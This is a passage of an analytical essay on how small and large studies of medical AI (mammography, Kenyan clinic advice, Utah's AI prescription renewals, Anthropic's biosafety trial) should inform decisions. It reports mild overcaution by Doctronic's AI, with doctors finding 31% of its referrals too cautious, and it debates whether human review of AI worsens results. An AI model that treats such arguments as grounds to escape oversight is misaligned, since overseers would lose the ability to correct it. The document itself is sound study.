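Well before chatbots, researchers often ran small comparisons of doctors with AI programs that read medical images. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 of these studies. The median study compared its program with four experts. Sixty-one abstracts reported that AI did at least as well as clinicians, but only 31 papers called for further prospective studies or trials. None of the 23 abstracts that described AI as better than clinicians mentioned that need. Seven papers claimed that the program was ready for clinical use, but only two of them reported testing it prospectively in a real clinic.

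Nagendran and colleagues found just two completed randomised trials. One tested a program for diagnosing cataracts in 350 children. The program was right 87% of the time and senior consultants 99%, although the same program had scored 98% in a non-randomised test. In the other trial, doctors using a program that points out polyps during a colonoscopy found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 29% of patients, compared with 20% without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a later trial of 685 patients that found a similar benefit, with adenoma detection rising from 40.4% to 54.8%.

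The results of small and large studies differed even more in mammography. Freeman, Geppert and colleagues (2021) reviewed both in *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes*. AI was more accurate than a single radiologist in all five small studies, which included 1,086 women in total. In three larger studies, with 79,910 women, 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist.

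The small and large studies differed in more than size. Nearly half the women in the small ones had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred at a real screening, and the radiologists read the images in a laboratory. The large studies had the opposite bias, against AI. They used the original radiologists' decisions, and women whom those radiologists recalled had further tests, so doctors were more likely to find any cancer they had. If AI flagged a cancer that the radiologist had missed, the study might never count it. Two of the three large studies also used largely overlapping groups of Swedish women, so "34 of 36" is less independent evidence than it sounds. Still, these results make the small studies' perfect record hard to believe.

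Research on mammography has improved since then. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 26 studies, among them a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women and an evaluation of a German screening programme with 463,094 women. But they rate the certainty of the evidence on AI's accuracy as very low. Mammography is one of the most thoroughly studied uses of medical AI, so practice may have improved less elsewhere. Papers on language models have got worse in at least one way, because their abstracts increasingly draw conclusions about "AI" in general.

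### What pooling can and cannot repair

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate, which reduces chance error for the same reason a bigger sample does. If ten similar studies each have a standard error of 8 points, their average has a standard error of 8/√10 ≈ 2.5 points.

Pooling studies doesn't remove a bias they share. Suppose AI is no better than doctors, but all ten studies use written cases that favour it by 6 points. A typical study would find a 6-point lead for AI, with an interval from −10 to 22, which is too wide to conclude much from. The pooled estimate would also be 6 points and just as wrong, but it would look much more certain because its interval would be 1 to 11. If disappointing studies also stay unpublished, the bias grows, and combining more of the published ones won't help.

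Pooling can also hide real differences between studies. A common measure of these differences is I², the percentage of the variation between results that goes beyond what chance would produce. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled 14 studies of AI reading mammograms on its own and found an I² of 97.4%. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the program scores a randomly chosen woman with cancer higher than a randomly chosen woman without it. The pooled AUC was 0.890, with an interval from 0.858 to 0.915. But the prediction interval, the range where another study's result would probably fall, ran from 0.731 to 0.960, so a hospital's own system could perform much worse than the pooled figure.

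The choice of which results to include can also change a review's pooled estimate. One Swedish study had tested three AI systems, and Ciurescu and colleagues first used the result for the best one, which had an AUC of 0.956. After peer review they switched to the middle one, with an AUC of 0.922, because always choosing the best system would raise the pooled estimate.

Two mammography reviews from 2026 show how much the choice of studies can matter. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled 13 studies with 1.03 million screens and found that programmes with AI detected 1.01 times as many cancers as conventional double reading (0.96 to 1.07). Ciurescu and colleagues pooled five non-randomised studies of AI in use and found 1.22 times as many (1.08 to 1.37), with low heterogeneity (I² of 19%). The intervals don't overlap. Each estimate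 is an average of the studies that met that review's rules, not a general fact about AI and mammograms.

Pooling results from different models is a particular problem in reviews of language models. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison*, which covers generative AI and physicians, combined 83 studies from June 2018 to June 2024 and reports an overall accuracy of 52.1% for the AI. That figure averages over models of very different ability and cases of very different difficulty, so it does not describe any single model a hospital could buy.

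### Do language models help doctors on average?

Single trials are too small to detect a modest benefit, so pooled results have been more useful for this question. Feuerriegel's *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and found a gain of 0.20 standard deviations (0.12 to 0.29). An update by Tretow and colleagues, summarised in Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026), covers 42 studies up to June 2026 and found a gain of 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27).

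The unit here is Hedges' g, the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If doctors' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a g of 0.22 is a gain of about 3 points. A trial that gives each doctor one overall score would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/0.22² ≈ 324

doctors in each group to have 80% power to detect it. The trial by Goh and colleagues had 50 doctors altogether, so its failure to find a significant benefit is quite compatible with the pooled result.

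Adding 27 studies nearly halved the width of the interval but barely changed the estimate. This is a little surprising, because the models improved enormously between the two versions of the review. Better models may not help doctors much more than older ones did, or many of the added studies may have tested old models, as randomised trials usually do.

The interval is narrow, but according to Yesil Science, the benefit varied widely with the medical specialty and the model, and most of the studies were preprints or took place in simulated settings. If written cases make AI look more helpful than it is with real patients, the combined estimate from all 42 studies could be precise but still overstate the benefit in practice.

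### Three trials from 2026

A randomised trial in a working clinic avoids many of these problems. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a test of an AI tool in Kenya. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial. The other recent trial, ALLIANCE, used written cases to test Prof. Valmed, a language-model program that can be sold for medical use under European rules. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes the ALLIANCE results.

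| | Kenyan clinics | ALLIANCE | MASAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance assigned | 103 clinical officers | 82 physicians | 105,934 women |
| Cases | 9,691 patients | Three written cases | One screening for each woman |
| AI | GPT-4o, built into the patient records | Prof. Valmed | A commercial program that scores mammograms |
| Comparison | The same records without AI | Any resource except language models | Two radiologists for each mammogram |
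| Main outcome | Treatment failure within 14 days | Correct first diagnosis | Cancers that appear between screenings |
| With AI | 2.2% | 33.3% | 1.55 per 1,000 |
| Without AI | 2.0% | 35.0% | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Estimated ratio | Odds 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) | Odds 0.99 | Rate 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |

None of the three trials found a statistically significant difference in its main outcome, but they support very different conclusions because they were designed to show different things.

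### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Clinical officers in Kenya diagnose and treat patients after a three-year diploma. In the trial, 52 of them had a tool called AI Consult, which checked their notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal. The other 51 worked without it. Treatment failure meant that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Doctors judged each possible failure without knowing which patients had received AI-assisted care.

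Slightly more treatments failed with AI than without it (102 compared with 94), but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. Adjustment can reverse the direction because the two groups of clinicians were spread differently across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, those with AI saw 1,088 of the trial's patients and those without it saw 401, while at the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at clinics like Zimmerman did worse for reasons unrelated to AI, the raw counts would make AI look worse than it was. The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but the benefit appears only after adjustment and isn't statistically significant even then, so it needs confirming.

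Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Their interval makes a benefit that large unlikely, but it doesn't exclude a reduction of a quarter, which would matter a great deal across millions of visits. To detect that smaller reduction with the same power and allowance for clustering, a trial would need well over 30,000 patients.

The tool did improve the records. When reviewers rated 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI (1.28 to 2.36), with similar gains for the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be in the writing rather than the care. A panel judged 92% of 1,000 red-alert messages mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of them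 and ignored 23.2%.

Devex describes a large earlier study of AI Consult by OpenAI and the clinics' operator, Penda Health. Across nearly 40,000 visits, the tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. The trial also found better records and plans, but it measured what happened to patients afterwards, whereas the earlier study's headline numbers counted errors in care. Many patients recover from a minor illness even after a mistake.

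One of the clinicians, quoted by Michigan Public (2026), credits the tool with helping her catch a heart defect in a baby she would otherwise have sent home. Her story and the trial's result can both be true, because such cases are rare and a missed heart defect may cause no obvious trouble within 14 days. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* puts the improved decisions in its headline and the lack of a significant difference for patients in the line below.

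### Certified software that saved time

ALLIANCE, by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues, is a recent trial but not a large one. The physicians diagnosed three rheumatic diseases from published case reports. Those using the Prof. Valmed software were clearly faster, averaging 94 seconds per case compared with 206 for the others. The accuracy figures correspond to 42 correct answers out of 126 with the software and 42 out of 120 without it. Even if one ignores that each doctor answered three cases, the interval for the difference runs from about 14 percentage points worse with the software to 10 points better.

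So the trial doesn't show that the software saves time without reducing accuracy, or that it was useless. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that both groups answered once before consulting anything and then improved by about 11 points. Prof. Valmed helped about as much as the other resources, which could be anything except language models, according to the trial's registration, reproduced by Syfrah. Confidence rose faster than accuracy. Doctors with the software were 57% confident on average and right 33% of the time.

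A year earlier, some of the same researchers had found a large gain in accuracy. In *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025) gave three written cases to 68 students. Those with a language model got 77.5% right and those without it 32.4%, but those with the model were slower, taking 505 seconds per case instead of 287. In ALLIANCE, AI help did not improve accuracy, but it made participants faster.

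ALLIANCE had only 14 more participants than the student study and just as few cases, and it tested physicians instead of students, so it doesn't clearly overturn the earlier result. The AI systems also performed very differently on their own. The students' model scored 71.6%, whereas Prof. Valmed scored 33.3%, which is what it would get by solving the same one of the three cases every time. A tool that is right a third of the time can't raise accuracy to 77% unless its users reach most of the correct answers without it. With only three cases, a different set might have produced another result.

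### Breast screening in Sweden

In MASAI, an AI program scored each mammogram in the intervention group from 1 to 10, and radiologists could see what it had flagged. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, mammograms with a score of 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in most of Europe.

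*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the full trial, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and those without it found 5.0, a ratio of 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51). The number of readings fell by 44%. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had found a ratio of 1.2 with a p-value of 0.052. The result was still uncertain after that many women because screening finds so few cancers.

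Some cancers that screening finds would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers isn't necessarily good. A better check is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI as no worse if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more in these cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval was a rise of 18%, so AI narrowly met that standard.

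AusDoc's headline claims more than that. The 12% reduction corresponds to roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, and chance could easily produce a difference of 11 among more than 100,000 women. ecancer also reports the reduction as a finding. The case for using AI doesn't depend on it, because radiologists are scarce and a programme has good reason to nearly halve their reading if it can do so without missing many more cancers. Gommers and colleagues also found that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and gave no more false alarms. They write that health services may consider adopting it, which seems a fair conclusion for programmes like Sweden's.

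MASAI's results favoured AI, as those of the small laboratory studies of mammography had, but at least one radiologist still looked at every image, so the trial didn't test whether AI reads mammograms better than a radiologist. Its results are also consistent with the large studies that found AI worse than a single radiologist, since a program can be good at choosing which images need a second reader and still be too inaccurate to work alone.

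Ciurescu and colleagues pooled MASAI with two other prospective trials and got a detection ratio of 1.13, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.55, which is wider than MASAI's own. The interval is wide because the trials disagreed and because, with only three of them, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.3 instead of 1.96. MASAI alone is probably the better guide for a country whose screening works like Sweden's, but the wider interval better reflects the uncertainty for a country whose screening works differently.

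### What large trials leave open

MASAI enrolled its first participant in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because interval cancers can take two years to appear. The Kenyan trial enrolled patients between April and July 2025 and was published only about a year later, but by then GPT-4o was far behind the best models. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark" for that reason. A newer model might give better advice, though clinicians would still have to be persuaded to follow it.

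Reviews add a further delay. In September 2026, Ciurescu and colleagues wrote that results on interval cancers were "still awaited", although those from the MASAI trial had been published eight months earlier. The review missed them because its search covered only papers up to the end of 2025.

Even a trial with thousands of patients can be too small to detect effects on the outcomes that matter most. The Kenyan trial recorded 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths, too few to show whether AI prevents or causes serious harm. Simulations for the trial suggested that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend it. MASAI included more than 100,000 women but did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

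Each trial also tested one product in one health system. In the United States a single radiologist often reads each mammogram, so a system that replaces the second reading would save much less of radiologists' time there. The Kenyan clinics belong to a private urban network that already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, which left less for AI to improve. A clinic without those checks might gain more from the same tool, but its staff might be less likely to notice wrong advice.

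## How the numbers enter deployment decisions

Hospitals and regulators rarely have a large trial of the exact AI system they are considering, so they often have to rely on a headline number from a smaller study. That number usually describes accuracy on test cases. A sound decision also depends on what the system will do for the patients and staff involved, how much harm each kind of error causes, and what would happen without AI. Without it, patients might see a careful doctor or a hurried one, wait three months, or get no treatment.

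### When the more accurate system does more harm

In an invented example, AI and doctors each diagnose 100 similar patients. The AI is right 67 times and the doctors 55 times, but the AI makes more severe errors.

| Per 100 patients | AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 27 | 41 |
| Severe errors | 6 | 4 |
| All errors | 33 | 45 |
| Harm, if a severe error costs ten times a minor one | 87 | 81 |

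The AI's total harm is 27 + 6 × 10 = 87, and the doctors' is 41 + 4 × 10 = 81. The AI is clearly more accurate but does slightly more harm. If a severe error is w times as harmful as a minor one, they do equal harm when 27 + 6w = 41 + 4w, which gives w = 7. The AI does less harm only when w is below 7. An accuracy study can't measure w, because w depends on how much patients would give up to avoid one outcome rather than another.

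A difference in severe errors is also much harder to detect. A study with 80% power needs about 255 patients on each side to detect the 12-point gap in accuracy, but about 1,860 on each side to detect the difference between severe error rates of 6% and 4%. A comparison that is large enough to show which side is more accurate can therefore be far too small to show which makes fewer severe errors.

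The answer can change again depending on what patients would get without AI. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients can't get an appointment, and going without a diagnosis causes 150 units of harm per 100 patients. Total harm under the present arrangement is then 0.8 × 81 + 0.2 × 150 ≈ 95, which is worse than using AI for everyone (87). Keeping the doctors and offering AI only to the 20 patients who would otherwise see nobody would be better still, at about 82. A comparison of AI with doctors can't show this because it leaves out the people who have no doctor.

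### The argument for AI without doctors

In August 2026, *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, his research colleague Abe Baker-Butler, and Neal and Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI working alone is likely to provide better care than doctors, even doctors with AI, at tasks that don't involve physical procedures. They name five: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic diseases. They expect AI to be ready for some of this work by 2030. They conclude that this prospect "is unsettling but seems probable", as quoted by epocrates.

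Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the main evidence, much of which comes from simulated comparisons by Google and Microsoft. In Google's 159 acted consultations, for example, judges rated the AI favourably 97% of the time for drawing out a patient's complaint, and doctors 50% of the time. Microsoft's figures come from 56 cases in the 2025 version of its study, in which doctors worked without references.

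In another comparison, OpenAI's o3 model scored 60% on 377 difficult cases, and 20 internists scored 15.9% on 302 of them. The Google study by McDuff and colleagues also tested 20 doctors on 302 cases, so researchers probably reused that older human baseline for o3.

The best evidence for deployment is a 2023 randomised trial of a voice-based AI that adjusted insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes. Patients who used it reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The trial tested the AI on real patients, against the care they would otherwise have had. The AI may have done better because it could change the dose between appointments, rather than because it had better judgement. A clinic would have good reason to use it either way, but the trial provides little evidence about AI diagnosis.

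The essay's strongest argument is that having a doctor check an AI's work may make the results worse, although most people assume it makes the AI safer. Emanuel and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which adding a person helped when people were better than the AI at the task. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose the AI is right in a share a of cases, and a doctor who checks its answers corrects a share f of the wrong ones but spoils a share s of the right ones. Checking improves accuracy only if

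(1 − a) × f > a × s

If the AI is right 67% of the time, a doctor who overrides it improves accuracy only by correcting its wrong answers at more than about twice the rate at which they spoil its right ones, which doesn't seem hard. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, quotes Emanuel's example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. With that AI, even a doctor who caught every mistake would lower accuracy by wrongly changing more than about one right answer in 1,000.

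This reasoning is sound, but it needs a value of *a* for real clinics, and the simulated studies mostly put AI accuracy between 60% and 90%. It also treats all errors as equal. A doctor who adds ten minor errors and prevents two severe ones lowers accuracy, but reduces total harm if a severe error does ten times as much harm as a minor one. A hospital could also have doctors review only the cases where a mistake would be dangerous, instead of all or none.

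Robert Wachter, a doctor who has written a book about AI in medicine, accepts that AI often does better than doctors when someone has already selected the facts. He doubts that it can get those facts from patients, and cites the Oxford study by Bean and colleagues. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who object that the Oxford participants were describing someone else's illness. A person with the worst headache of their life would presumably say so, but a participant reading about one might type "bad headache". The criticism is fair, but it doesn't justify their verdict that this is "just a bad study", because real patients also leave out details when they don't know which ones matter.

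Emanuel and Baker-Butler have better evidence in Zeltzer and colleagues' study of 461 real visits. An AI system questioned each patient online and recommended treatment, then a doctor with access to that recommendation made their own. The AI's recommendations were better overall. This goes well beyond tests on written cases, but the doctors may not have read the AI's recommendations, and the study compared the quality of the advice rather than patient outcomes.

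Two of the essay's four authors have a financial interest in its conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which provides primary care online, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. In another article, on the Khosla Ventures site, Vinod Khosla discloses his stake in a primary-care start-up that his son co-founded and calls for experiments "that put AI in control".

The American Medical Association, which disputed the essay, represents doctors whose work the essay proposes to automate. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that performing a diagnostic test isn't the same as practising medicine. His more useful objection was that some of the cited studies were simulations rather than blinded trials, and that some contradicted the essay's conclusion, according to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), which summarises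 a report in *Wired*. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence is simulated and that a few recent studies found that doctors matched or beat AI.

Sumant Ranji, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, argues in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that studies of AI risk repeating a mistake from past efforts to improve hospital care. Hospitals often got better at things that are easy to measure, such as following a guideline, without patients doing any better. Ranji gives the Kenyan trial as an example of this risk. He is right about what researchers should measure, but he treats the trial's inconclusive result on treatment failure as if it showed no effect.

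Emanuel agrees that too few studies have taken place in real clinics. He attributes this to a lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment, which makes such studies hard to run. If so, a regulator who waits for real-world data before permitting anything may wait a long time. Emanuel calls for decisions in the essay, but it may not have caused any. In the same week, the US Food and Drug Administration published a discussion paper that considered assessing AI devices somewhat as doctors are assessed, but the timing alone is no evidence that the essay influenced it.

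### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah had already tried one way around this problem. Its AI office can temporarily waive state rules for a company that wants to test a product, and in October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose chatbot answers health questions. Since January 2026 the chatbot has handled 30-, 60- and 90-day prescription renewals for about 190 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

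Doctronic's proposal, part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), relies on a study of 500 online urgent-care visits. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Doctronic concluded that its AI could make clinical decisions comparable to those of human providers.

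The 99.2% is a precise figure, since 496 matches out of 500 give an interval from 98.0% to 99.7%. But it comes from patients with new complaints, and Utah had to decide about prescription renewals. Someone renewing a prescription already has a diagnosis and a drug, and the risk is that something, such as the patient's kidney function, has changed since a doctor prescribed it. An AI could be excellent at recognising a sinus infection but poor at noticing that a blood thinner is no longer safe.

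Agreement also counts as a match when the AI and the clinician make the same mistake. Plans matched much more often than diagnoses, so many patients must have had the same plan under two different diagnoses. This is common with minor illnesses, and it makes agreement on treatment a fairly easy test. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that company scientists wrote the study and that nobody had independently reviewed it.

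The study was one influence on the decision. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) reports that officials said the 500-case analysis helped inform them, and Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) writes that the data "impressed" the state's Department of Commerce. The state also consulted doctors and pharmacists, who had it remove several drugs from the list before the launch. News coverage is weaker evidence of influence. Deseret News (2026) put the 99% match among the key points of its story on the launch, which shows that the figure was publicized, but not that anybody acted on it. Readers could easily have mistaken it for a result about renewals.

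By May 2026 the state was making a different and better argument. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the pilot with the ways people already renew prescriptions. Pharmacists in Utah can give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. Online clinics renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen, and in ordinary practices a covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little individual review. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary-care provider. The office therefore decided to encourage, but not require, access to a patient's full medical record.

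The memorandum acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and past test results matter most for long-term conditions. It also says that the safety of AI renewals "currently cannot be characterized with confidence". Its argument about full records is weaker. The office reasons that they would add little protection because the list already excludes the drugs for which they matter most. Yet the memorandum asks for recent laboratory results before the AI renews certain blood thinners and a diuretic still on the list, and it recommends removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list.

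The office also considered who bears the cost of an error. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The memorandum proposes deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the limit for renewal decisions.

### What Utah's safeguards can detect

The agreement sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each renewal afterwards. After that, doctors review a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. Pharmacists and patients can ask for a human decision at any point, and the state can end the pilot at any time. The agreement lists what the company must measure but sets no passing result, so the state could accept almost any agreement rate and let the pilot continue.

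The first two phases are too small to rule out rare but serious harms. By the rule of three, if no serious harm occurs among 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. With 1,250 patients, it could be as high as 0.24%. Sampling in the third phase can also miss rare dangers. If 10 of 10,000 renewals are dangerous, a 5% random sample has about a 60% chance of including none of them, and a 10% sample has about a 35% chance. Reviewing every renewal of the riskiest drugs and fewer of the others would catch more dangerous renewals for the same effort.

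In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard of the agreement only afterwards. The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce wrote in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot was already operating safely because a doctor reviewed each decision. That is a good defence of the first phase, but safe renewals with a doctor checking each one are limited evidence that the AI would be safe without that check.

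About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. It also reported no robust evidence of benefit, since the state had left most measures of benefit for later phases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the results from the first five months, which were released in May.

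| Doctronic's decision | Share of requests | What the reviewing doctors thought |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72% | First reviewer agreed in 91%; first or second reviewer agreed in 97% |
| Pass to a doctor | 28% | Agreed in 69%; thought the AI too cautious in 31% |

Overall, the first doctor agreed with the AI about 85% of the time (0.72 × 91% + 0.28 × 69%). The company's 97% figure is higher partly because a second doctor looked at a renewal only when the first wanted more information, so the second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second doctors had also checked the renewals that the first approved, they would probably have questioned some.

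The reviewers worked for Doctronic, which the headline of TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* doesn't mention. The state has since begun an independent review. The figures from Doctronic's reviewers are still much more useful than the 99.2%, because they come from actual renewal requests. The mistakes also seem to be mostly on the safer side, with more unnecessary referrals than questionable renewals.

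Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. That would save doctors' time by turning some unnecessary referrals into renewals, but perhaps some necessary ones as well. The results so far would then come from a configuration no longer in use, so the count of 250 patients ought to start again.

Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told Perrone that Utah should have asked for data on renewals before the launch. The company could have run its AI on old renewal requests and compared its answers with doctors' decisions, at no risk to anyone. His objection applies most strongly to the later phases, because a doctor approved each request in the first phase, which made it a fairly safe way to collect the missing data. The pilot was still in that phase in August 2026.

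### A small trial of novices and a model's safeguards

AI developers also have to make decisions based on small trials. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, because it was concerned that the model might help people without specialist training make biological weapons. One of several tests behind this decision was a trial in which novices did a written exercise, with roughly eight to ten people in each group. According to the system card (the safety report Anthropic published with the model), people with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%.

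That is about 2.5 times as high, but the estimate is very uncertain. The system card gives a margin of plus or minus 13 points for each average. If those are 95% intervals, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.4. Anthropic said only that it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous. A trial of this size can support that claim, which is weaker than saying the model is dangerous.

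A much larger trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, followed in February 2026. The research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with AI and the internet or with the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). An analysis that pooled the separate tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.6.

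So few people finished in the second, larger trial that the ratio between the two groups' completion rates could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 2.8, which doesn't rule out a gain as big as the one in the written exercise. The trials also measured different things, since a person can write a better plan with AI and still fail at the laboratory work. For both reasons, the second trial doesn't show that the first was a false alarm. It is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not make laboratory work easy for novices, but that result doesn't carry over to the stronger models of late 2026.

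The decision was reasonable given what Anthropic knew, mainly because one possible mistake was much worse than the other. Unnecessary safeguards annoy biologists whose legitimate questions the model refuses, but the company can relax them later. Leaving out necessary safeguards could lead to enormous harm that nobody could undo. The trial's influence is well documented, since Anthropic's own report includes it in the evidence, but several other tests pointed to the same concern, so the company might well have made the same decision without it.

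### The case for acting on thin evidence

Waiting for better evidence can also harm patients. Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite an estimate that American doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, and Utah's memorandum cites one of 125,000 deaths a year from people not taking their medicines as prescribed. These totals show that the present system does a lot of harm, but they aren't estimates of what AI would prevent. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the medication problem to difficulty getting a prescription, but that includes being unable to afford the drug, which faster renewals don't help with.

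A staged rollout can be better than either refusing a system or adopting it everywhere. Suppose a tool would either prevent 20 serious harms per 10,000 patients or cause 30, and the two possibilities seem equally likely. Giving it to 100,000 patients at once would cause 50 extra harms on average (half of 300, less half of 200). Never using it would neither cause nor prevent any. If the health service instead starts with 10,000 patients and continues only if the results are good, it has an even chance of preventing 200 harms or causing 30, for an average of 85 prevented.

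This requires a first stage large enough to give the right answer. If 100 in 10,000 patients normally suffer such harm, a first stage of 10,000 would produce about 80 or 130 cases, which are fairly easy to tell apart. A first stage of 250 would produce about two or three. So a pilot as small as Utah's first phase is useful for finding common faults and learning why doctors disagree with the AI, but it can't show whether patients are better off.

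The pilot needs a comparison group as well as more patients. According to Utah's memorandum, people who choose an AI renewal may differ from those who don't, for instance by being younger or healthier. To address this, the state could draw lots among applicants, giving some access immediately and the rest three months later. Comparing missed doses and hospital visits between the two groups during those three months would measure the effect of the service itself. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* lists adherence, safety and cost among the things the pilot is tracking, so much of the necessary data should exist anyway.

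The other condition is that the decision can be reversed. Utah can cancel its agreement with Doctronic in a day, and patients would go back to renewing prescriptions as they did before. A clinic that dismissed half its doctors because an AI system scored higher on written cases can't rehire them as quickly, and the doctors who stayed may have lost some of their skill at working without AI.

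## How the numbers enter forecasts of AI progress

A forecast of AI progress is about systems that don't exist yet, so it needs a rate of change, which a single comparison can't give. Suppose a comparison shows AI scoring 20 points below doctors on a test. AI will catch up in four years if it gains 5 points a year, or in six months if it gains 40.

Estimating a rate of progress takes at least two comparisons, and both have errors. With 76 different cases each time, as in the emergency study, the change between two scores has a margin of error of about 15 points. The yearly rate is therefore uncertain by 30 points either way if the tests were six months apart, and by 7.5 points if they were two years apart. Two results also can't show whether progress is steady, speeding up or slowing down.

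### How far METR's slowdown should move a forecast

Before METR's 2025 programming trial, 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts predicted its result. They had a detailed description of the study, and METR offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate guess. Becker and colleagues report that the economists expected AI to shorten the tasks by 39%, and the machine-learning experts by 38%. With AI, the tasks took 19% longer. This raises the question of how far someone who had agreed with the economists should have changed their mind.

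Percentage changes in time multiply, so it's easier to work in logarithms. The economists' forecast of 39% less time is ln(0.61) = −0.494, and the trial's result of 19% more time is ln(1.19) = 0.174. We assume that the forecaster's uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.3, which means the forecaster is 95% sure that the time will be between 66% shorter and 10% longer. The trial's interval, from 2% to 39% longer, implies a standard error of 0.079.

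The usual method weights each number by one over its variance. That is 1/0.3² ≈ 11 for the forecast and 1/0.079² ≈ 160 for the trial, so the trial gets about 94% of the weight. The new estimate is

0.065 × (−0.494) + 0.935 × 0.174 = 0.131, or about 14% longer.

This treats 16 developers working on huge, familiar projects as a measure of AI's effect on programming in general. Assume instead that the true effect varies between settings with a standard deviation of 0.3. The trial's result can then differ from the general effect because of chance and because of the setting, and its variance becomes 0.079² + 0.3² ≈ 0.096. Its weight falls to 48%, and the new estimate is

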